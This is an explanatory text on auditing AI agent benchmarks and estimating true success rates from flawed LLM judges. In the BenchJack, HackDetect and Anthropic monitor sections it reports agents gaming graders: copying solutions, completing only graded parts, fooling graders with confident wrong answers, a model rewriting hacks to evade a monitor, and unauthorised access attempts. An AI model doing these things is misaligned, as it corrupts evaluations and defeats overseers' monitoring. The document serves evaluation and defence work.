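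Scores and labels can go wrong without any incentive. A careless final message can put a wrong patch into the training data even if the agent gains nothing by it. Taint tracking, a technique from computer security, suits these cases because it follows data instead of incentives. A program marks everything that comes from an untrusted source, here the agent, and passes the mark on to whatever anyone computes from it. With 1 for untrusted and 0 for trusted, a value $z$ gets

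$$\mathrm{taint}(z) = \max_{x \in \mathrm{inputs}(z)} \mathrm{taint}(x),$$

unless it comes from an independent check, which resets the mark to 0. An average of 99 test results and one self-report is therefore tainted.

The hard part is deciding which checks may reset the mark. Every test result depends on the agent's patch, so without resets the whole pipeline would be marked as tainted. But the marks would be useless if a judge that reads only the final message could reset them.

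Taint tracking works best with a provenance record of where each value came from and which program produced it. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) stored a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of every input to a system that writes verifiers automatically, so that they could trace each task package to the exact files behind it. They also blocked the code that generates verifiers from importing the code that scores them, so the correct labels couldn't reach the generator, whatever its instructions were.

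### Four test runs

A graph can only include the connections its authors know about, so the team also feeds some prepared runs through the pipeline.

| Test run | Reward | Success rate | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent submits nothing | 0 | Run dropped | None |
| Wrong patch, every item ticked, confident message | 0.2 | Failure | Fixed |
| Correct patch, nothing ticked, plain message | 1 | Pass | Not fixed |
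| The same correct patch and message, but another model's name in the record | 1 | Pass | Fixed |

The first run shows that the harness records a missing patch as an error and leaves it out of the denominator, so an agent could raise its success rate by giving up on hard tasks. The run with the wrong patch confirms that ticks and confident wording can earn credit, and the run with the correct patch confirms that the judge penalises a modest message. In the last run, the model's name affects the label even though the graph has no arrow for it, because the label script sends the judge the whole record.

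The repairs here are easy. The team can remove the checklist from the reward, count empty submissions as failures and take the label from the test result.

### What do-nothing agents have scored

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran a do-nothing agent on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, and 6% of the retail tasks. The do-nothing agent did so well because some simulated customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent should refuse these requests, which leaves the booking database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. An agent that printed the entire database did slightly better (40% and 9.6%) because a few tasks checked only whether the reply contained certain text.

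Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score wouldn't correct this. A real agent can fail those tasks by wrongly changing a booking, so passing them is some evidence of ability. But a well-founded refusal gets the same score as no reply at all.

The benchmark has since had many repairs. *𝜏³-Bench*, an announcement from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, describes tighter scoring and corrections to wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the October 2025 and March 2026 releases of tau2-bench. The newer release scores 112 of the 114 retail tasks partly on statements a judge must check, but only 40 of those tasks contain any statements. The airline tasks are still scored on the database and required text.

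In their November 2026 audit of tau2-bench, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing still earns full marks on 23 airline tasks. If the airline set still had its usual 50 tasks, that is 46%, a larger share than in 2025. On Princeton HAL's agent leaderboard, the *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks and links to a version without them. A tau-bench score therefore means little unless the release and task set are reported with it.

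Suspiciously good results can expose flaws in a metric, just as do-nothing agents can. During trial runs of CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed one type of attack. The agents could reach the target server by a shortcut, and closing it lowered success rates by 10%. Another check in the same benchmark looked for a command in a log without confirming that it had run, which overstated performance by 32.5%.

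### Near misses and harmless variations

A verifier that gives an empty run zero may still accept other bad work. Zhang and colleagues therefore prepared several outputs for each of 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench, knowing whether each output should pass. The verifier should accept the reference solution and an equivalent with a harmless extra step, but reject an empty run and a near miss, such as the reference solution with one step removed.

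The verifier made no errors on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near miss, catching only 53% of a task's near misses on average. On the remaining 24, an empty run left the database in the same state as the reference solution. The verifier never rejected an equivalent, so its only errors were accepting runs it should have rejected.

Careful test-writing reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues considered DeepSWE's hand-written verifiers the strongest they examined, but on 36 of its 106 tasks, the verifiers gave full marks to the reference fix with one block of its changes removed.

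However, an altered output isn't always wrong. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues shortened the reference scripts or corrupted their output files, and the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 results. Fifteen of these were effectively identical to the reference result, and the researchers checked the other 29 by hand. In all, 34 of the 44 met every requirement of the task. Only 10 exposed a fault in the tests, so counting all 44 would have exaggerated the problem more than fourfold.

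The prepared outputs also need to be tested. On some benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues deleted one check from a verifier and looked for any output whose verdict changed. If no verdict changed, their outputs had not covered that check.

### Changing one field and planting marked strings

Changing a single field works best when the rest of the record stays identical, but a judge may give different verdicts even on identical records. In the same audit, the judge for MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, did so for 72 of 500 tasks (14%). If the team changes the model's name in 100 records and 14 verdicts change, the name may have had no effect, but if 30 change, it probably matters. The team should first rerun the judge on unaltered records to see how much its verdicts vary.

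The order of the data can be such a field. In one test by Shao and colleagues, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that used this order scored 0.639, and 0.018 without it. Shuffling the variables before the test would remove the clue, and a program that can really infer causes should do just as well afterwards.

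To find a different kind of connection, the team can put a unique random string in each place that should stay separate, such as the hidden tests and the agent's private reasoning, and then search everything downstream for those strings. If the string from the hidden tests appears in the agent's context, the answers have leaked. If the string from the reasoning appears in the reward script's input, the script has access to text it should not receive, as in Anthropic's reward-code error.

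Marked strings, usually called canary strings, can also keep documents out of training. Anthropic uses them to exclude public alignment test sets from its training data. They only work when the text survives intact. A summary may drop the string while keeping the leaked answer, and a number calculated from the text won't contain it. Changing a field can still detect the text's influence in these cases.

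### BenchJack's attacks on ten benchmarks

These tests use a few prepared inputs, whereas an attacker keeps searching for new ones. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, which automates that search by directing a coding agent to attack benchmarks. BenchJack first maps where data under the agent's control reaches the evaluator, which is close to taint tracking. It then looks for eight classes of flaw and tries to turn them into a working attack. Programs that scan the code for risky operations help, but they can't find most logic errors.

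| Flaw class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs code that the agent controls |
| Judge prompt injection | Text in an answer can act as instructions to the judge |
| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it happens to contain the expected text |
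| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code doesn't check what it should |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator accepts a result that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that its task doesn't require |

Wang and colleagues attacked ten benchmarks in this way, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and WebArena, a test of web browsing. Each attack had to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Since one flaw that affects every task is enough for a perfect score, the number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger.

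Repairs stopped almost all the original attacks. But when BenchJack searched the repaired benchmarks again, it found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame basic design choices that small patches can't undo, such as running the agent and evaluator in the same environment.

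After three rounds of alternating attacks and repairs, the exploitable share fell below 10% on all four of the better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. BenchJack found no further attacks on those two, but this doesn't prove that none exist. Each round should also include known-correct outputs, because a verifier that rejects everything would also have an exploitable share of zero.

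### From an open path to a misleading score

BenchJack's near-perfect scores prove that the paths exist, but they don't reveal whether ordinary agents used them. Shao and colleagues addressed this question in July 2026 with HackDetect, which examines records of finished runs. It looks for a chain of three links:

$$\text{exposure} \rightarrow \text{use} \rightarrow \text{credit}.$$

An unintended shortcut inflates a score when the benchmark makes it available, the agent uses it, and the grader rewards the result. If an agent opens a hidden file but nothing from it affects the submission, the score is still valid. A copied answer that earns no points doesn't inflate the score either. A faulty grader can inflate a score even if the agent never uses a shortcut, for example by giving full marks to an empty submission.

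Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. It flagged 67% of the audited runs on Frontier Science, mostly because agents had found the research paper behind a question and copied its solution. It also flagged 67% on AutoLab, though that was only 24 of 36 runs. The share was at most 22% in every other group, and zero in five of them. For five benchmarks, the researchers examined only runs that already looked suspicious, so those shares don't estimate how common the problem is.

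Where they had a suitable comparison, Shao and colleagues also measured how much the shortcut had inflated the score:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}.$$

In five paired cases, $G$ ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap came from an empty submission that received full marks. These are selected cases with a known shortcut and a usable comparison, so they show how large the inflation can be but can't be used to estimate its typical size. The smallest gap, on Frontier Science, is the difference in average score between runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the other runs (0.403). Some of that gap may reflect other differences between the runs.

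HackDetect relies on a judge to connect the three links. On 53 human-labelled Frontier Science runs, it found 29 of the 38 copied solutions, and 94% of the runs it flagged did involve copying. But it flagged two of the 12 runs in which the agent derived the answer honestly. If those rates applied to a benchmark where only 5% of runs involved copying, about four in five flagged runs would be honest. Twelve honest runs are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. On a separate set of 21 runs from another benchmark, HackDetect agreed with every human label.

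### Monitors kept out of training

Developers also check their training environments before use. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had used such checks to find and fix numerous problems, including potential reward hacks, before training Claude Mythos Preview. It also admitted that the checks had not caught every faulty environment in time and that it had not measured their effectiveness.

Anthropic therefore monitors the runs during training too. In a test on realistic reward hacks, a key part of this monitoring detected about 90% of them often enough for Anthropic to treat them as a severe issue. The misses included attempts in which the model completed only the graded part of a task, and one in which it stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

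Anthropic compares its use of such monitors to the usual division of data in machine learning, where developers fit a model on a training set, adjust it using a validation set and keep a test set for the end. It treats its training monitors, alignment audits and deployment monitoring as the test set and doesn't train directly on their results. When one of them reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a separate, simple evaluation to develop a remedy and takes the data for the remedy from a third source.

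An Anthropic experiment suggests why this separation matters. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacks to make the monitor less likely to notice them. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every hack often enough for it to count as severe. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 versions, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor, but a developer who did would create similar pressure to evade it.

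The separation isn't perfect, because people still read the monitors' findings and change the training in response. After early internal use revealed problems such as unauthorised attempts to gain access, Anthropic added training environments that penalise such behaviour. To reduce the risk that the model would learn only to pass the tests, it made these environments different from its evaluations and didn't repeatedly check them against the evaluations during development.

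### Wrong and outdated audits

Language models now do much of the auditing, and they produce many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues used one to review the verifiers for 82 tasks in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. It reported 723 suspected defects, nearly all of which cited real code, but a second model assigned to refute them rejected all but 158. Most rejections were on the grounds that the behaviour was intended or the problem exaggerated. The researchers then ran counterexamples for 70 findings, confirming 36 and refuting two. Most of the others were inconclusive because even the reference solution didn't get full marks on their system. Execution confirmed defects in 27 of the 82 tasks, and including untested findings raises that count to 62.

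An audit can also miss defects. In the Terminal-Bench 2.0 audit, Buchanan and colleagues report 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall against the final list of 28 repaired tasks, which corresponds to finding 20 of the 28 and wrongly flagging 15 others. These figures may overstate the audit's accuracy, since it had helped to produce the list. The audit is accurate enough to decide which tasks a person should look at first, but not to approve repairs by itself.

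Even a correct audit eventually goes out of date. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated review and deliberate attacks before its release, yet within months it had more than 50 open user reports of defective tasks. Auditing models were poor at recognising tasks that had broken because outside software or websites changed, so Buchanan and colleagues instead rerun the reference solution and treat a failure as evidence that something has changed.

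A new agent can also invalidate an audit by finding a shortcut that earlier agents never used. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend another audit after any change to the tasks, agents, harness or scoring code. The team in the example could store hashes of its three scripts, the judge's prompt and the harness with every score it publishes. When a hash changes or the team tests a new model, it should repeat the four test runs before comparing new scores with old ones.

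## Estimating the true rate from a flawed judge

Even a pipeline with no exploitable shortcuts may rely on a judge that makes mistakes. Verifying every run with stronger tests or human review often costs too much, but a team can verify some runs, measure how often the judge is wrong, and use that error rate to estimate the true success rate. The estimate can correct a published score but not individual training labels.

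### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a share $p$ of the runs succeeded, the judge accepts a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the others. In total it accepts

$$q = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for medical screening, where the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people who are ill. If a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20 accepts 60% of the runs, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or about 53%.

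When the true rate is 80%, this judge's false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. The raw share is too high below that rate and too low above it. The judge also shrinks differences between agents, so true rates of 50% and 60% would appear as 57.5% and 65%.

A team has to estimate the TPR and FPR from runs with known outcomes, and the correction magnifies any error in those estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance for $n$ judged runs, $m_1$ known successes and $m_0$ known failures:

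$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}.$$

The denominator shrinks quickly as the two rates approach each other. With a true rate of 53%, a TPR of 0.95, 1,000 judged runs and 100 known outcomes of each kind, the margins of error are:

| FPR | TPR − FPR | Share accepted | 95% margin of error |
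|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 60% | ±7 points |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 74% | ±13 points |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 88% | ±32 points |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 93% | ±78 points |

If the judge accepts correct and incorrect items at the same rate, it accepts the same share whatever the true rate is, and the correction divides by zero. Too few labels can also produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three labelled examples of titles that didn't exist, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

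With enough labels, the correction works well when its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, using 200 labelled examples. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, a share called coverage. Intervals based on the raw verdicts had almost no coverage except at a few true rates. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias for all six models, and coverage was 95% to 99%.

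Even with good coverage, the judge may not have saved any work. In the first row of the table, the team could have ignored the judge, verified 200 random runs and obtained a margin of 6.9 points, slightly narrower than the corrected one. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs needs at least 85% accuracy for the correction to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited judged runs. None of the seven judges they assessed this way on Chatbot Arena reached that threshold, although GPT-4.1 mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

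### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach, usually shortened to PPI. The judge reads every run, people verify a random sample, and the team subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from its overall score:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{f}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - Y_j).$$

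The first sum covers the $N$ runs with only a judge's verdict $\tilde{f}_i$. The second covers the $n$ runs with both a verdict $f_j$ and a verified outcome $Y_j$.

Suppose a team has 1,100 runs and verifies 100 of them at random. The judge accepts 600 of the other 1,000. Of the verified runs, 53 succeeded and the judge accepted 50 of those, while 47 failed and it accepted 9. It therefore gave nine undeserved passes and withheld three deserved ones, an average error of +6 points. The estimate is 60% − 6% = 54%, with a 95% margin of

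$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f-Y)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{f})}{N}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1164}{100} + \frac{0.24}{1000}} \approx 7.3 \text{ points}.$$

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts on 1,000 runs, uncorrected | 60.0% | 57.0% to 63.0% |
| 100 verified runs alone | 53.0% | 43.2% to 62.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 54.3% | 45.2% to 63.5% |
| PPI | 54.0% | 46.7% to 61.3% |
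| PPI++ | 53.7% | 47.0% to 60.4% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest only because it ignores the judge's mistakes. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) gives a narrower interval than the 100 verified runs alone because the judge's error is zero on 88 of those runs, so the error varies less from run to run than the outcome does. Without the judge, the team would have to verify about 177 runs to get an interval as narrow as PPI's.

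A poor judge can make PPI worse than the verified runs alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight $\lambda$ that determines how much the judge counts:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{unverified}} - \bar{f}_{\text{verified}}),$$

where the bars denote averages. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is about 0.70, which makes the 100 verified runs worth about 213.

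Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and treated a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49 votes) as verified. Over 1,000 random splits, nominal 90% intervals from the raw verdicts had zero coverage in several cases. PPI++ coverage stayed close to 90%, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true value but were nearly useless, at 76 to 96 points wide. Both judges were weak, with TPR − FPR between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, the verified votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing.

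Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of verified outputs needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions appeared only when strong models judged much weaker ones. A developer testing a new model that may be better than its judge should therefore expect a smaller reduction than the example suggests.

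The judge must also be independent of the verified sample. If a team adjusts the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 100 verified runs, its average error on those runs will understate its error on other runs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data in this way makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

### Choosing the runs to verify

A random sample supports these estimates because it represents all the runs. A sample of suspicious runs is better for finding faults but gives the wrong rate. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 runs, and the team verifies 50 flagged runs and 50 others, finding 10 successes among the flagged runs and 28 among the others. The plain average is 38%, but weighting each group by its share of all runs gives about 52%. The plain average is too low because half the sample came from the flagged runs, which are only a tenth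 of the total and succeed less often.

The team can correct this by weighting each verified run by one over its chance of selection, $\pi_i$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{verified}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{10 \times 2 + 28 \times 18}{1000} = 52.4\%.$$

Each flagged run had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so each one selected stands for two runs. Each selected run that was not flagged stands for 18. The method fails if some runs had no chance of selection. For example, a team that verified only flagged runs could not recover the overall rate with any weights.

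Unequal sampling can reduce the number of labels needed if the team chooses the probabilities well. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, verify a larger share of the cases where a model is uncertain and still obtain valid confidence intervals. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) groups test items by a second model's uncertainty and samples more from the groups where results should vary most. This method needed on average 22.9% fewer expert labels than uniform sampling for the same precision.

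Very small selection probabilities are risky, though, because a run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts a thousand times if the team draws it. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that sampling according to a language model's stated confidence often produced wide intervals for this reason. Moving the probabilities partway back towards uniform was almost never worse than using either confidence-based or uniform sampling alone. A simple random sample is a sensible choice for a team without evidence that its uncertainty scores are good.

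### Error rates that change with the agent

Verified runs are expensive, so evaluators may want to reuse them for a new agent. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the true success rate changes, provided the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. PPI lacks this advantage. Suppose the verified runs come from an older agent with a 75% success rate, and the new agent's true rate is 53%. The example judge overestimates the older agent's rate by only about 1 point and the new agent's by nearly 7, so PPI would correct too little and report about 59% for the new agent.

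But a new agent can also change the judge's error rates. Suppose the old agent succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 48%, but the new agent's failures are more convincing and raise the FPR from 0.20 to 0.35. The judge accepts 57.5% of the old agent's runs and 63.8% of the new agent's. Correcting the second figure with the old error rates gives 58.4%. The new agent is actually 2 points worse, but it appears 6.3 points better in the raw scores and 8.4 points better after the correction.

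Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but scores from two judges placed Gemma 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that applied the same judge error rates to both models increased those deficits to 21.8 and 33.0 points, with confidence intervals entirely below zero. Both judges were much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. PPI++ with separate labels for each model ranked the two correctly but overstated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points.

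*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied the same problem on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using patches from 35 configurations of one coding agent. Three judges saw only the issue and the patch. Their median false positive rates were 40% to 66%, and GPT-6 Sol's false positive rate ranged from 2% to 69% across configurations. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable configurations. The same pattern appeared with eight configurations of a different agent, OpenHands.

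Li then compared 20 pairs of successive versions. The difference between versions in the judges' raw scores was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of 60 comparisons worse. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, finished only part of the data before an outage. On that part, its error rose much less, from 3.5 points before the correction to 5.2 after.

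A judge can also reverse a ranking by applying a different standard. On tau-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the benchmark's own reward, but 17.8 points above it with GPT-6 Sol as the judge. The judge often rejected Claude conversations that were successful by the reward because Claude called tools and wrote to the customer in the same turn. The benchmark's airline and retail policies forbid this, but the reward doesn't penalize it. An evaluation team has to decide which standard it wants before it corrects the scores.

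To compare two versions, Li recommends verifying both on the same random tasks and estimating the difference directly. With 80 tasks, PPI++ intervals for the SWE-bench pairs had about 94% coverage, compared with 80% for intervals from the judges alone. But the judges did little to reduce the verification needed, since the intervals averaged 14.2 points wide with a judge and 14.9 without one. Sampling more heavily from tasks where the judge's verdicts on the two versions differed didn't help either (15.0 points).

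### Trained agents and faulty gold checks

Training an agent against a judge can also raise the judge's FPR, as happened with the trigger words "python" and "Certainly". Suppose the example judge's FPR rises from 0.20 to 0.60 while the true success rate stays at 53%. The judge now accepts 79% of the runs, and correcting this with the old error rates still gives 78%. Verifying a new random sample of runs makes the estimate unbiased again, but as TPR − FPR approaches zero, the judge's verdicts add no information and the estimate depends entirely on the verified runs.

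All these methods treat the verified outcomes, often called gold labels, as true. If those labels are wrong, the correction estimates the wrong quantity. Suppose the gold labels come from a test suite that accepts every correct patch and 10% of the wrong ones. If the true rate is 50%, the PPI estimate will converge to 55% as the team tests more runs, and the confidence interval will shrink around that figure.

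A second language model is a risky source of gold labels because it may make the same mistakes as the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the same provider or family as the judge.

Li used test results as gold labels and had GPT-5.5 review a sample of them with access to the human fix. The reviewer disputed the test result for 23% of the patches that failed the tests but were accepted by most judges, and for 49% of those that passed but were rejected by most judges. When all the judges agreed with the tests, it disputed only 3%. Adjusting for these disputes lowered the judges' average false positive rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points. This is some evidence that faulty tests don't explain the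 high rates, but the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human had yet reviewed the patches.

Human labels can inherit the judge's mistakes too. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed reviewers the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases them towards agreeing with it. A team can avoid the problem by hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided.
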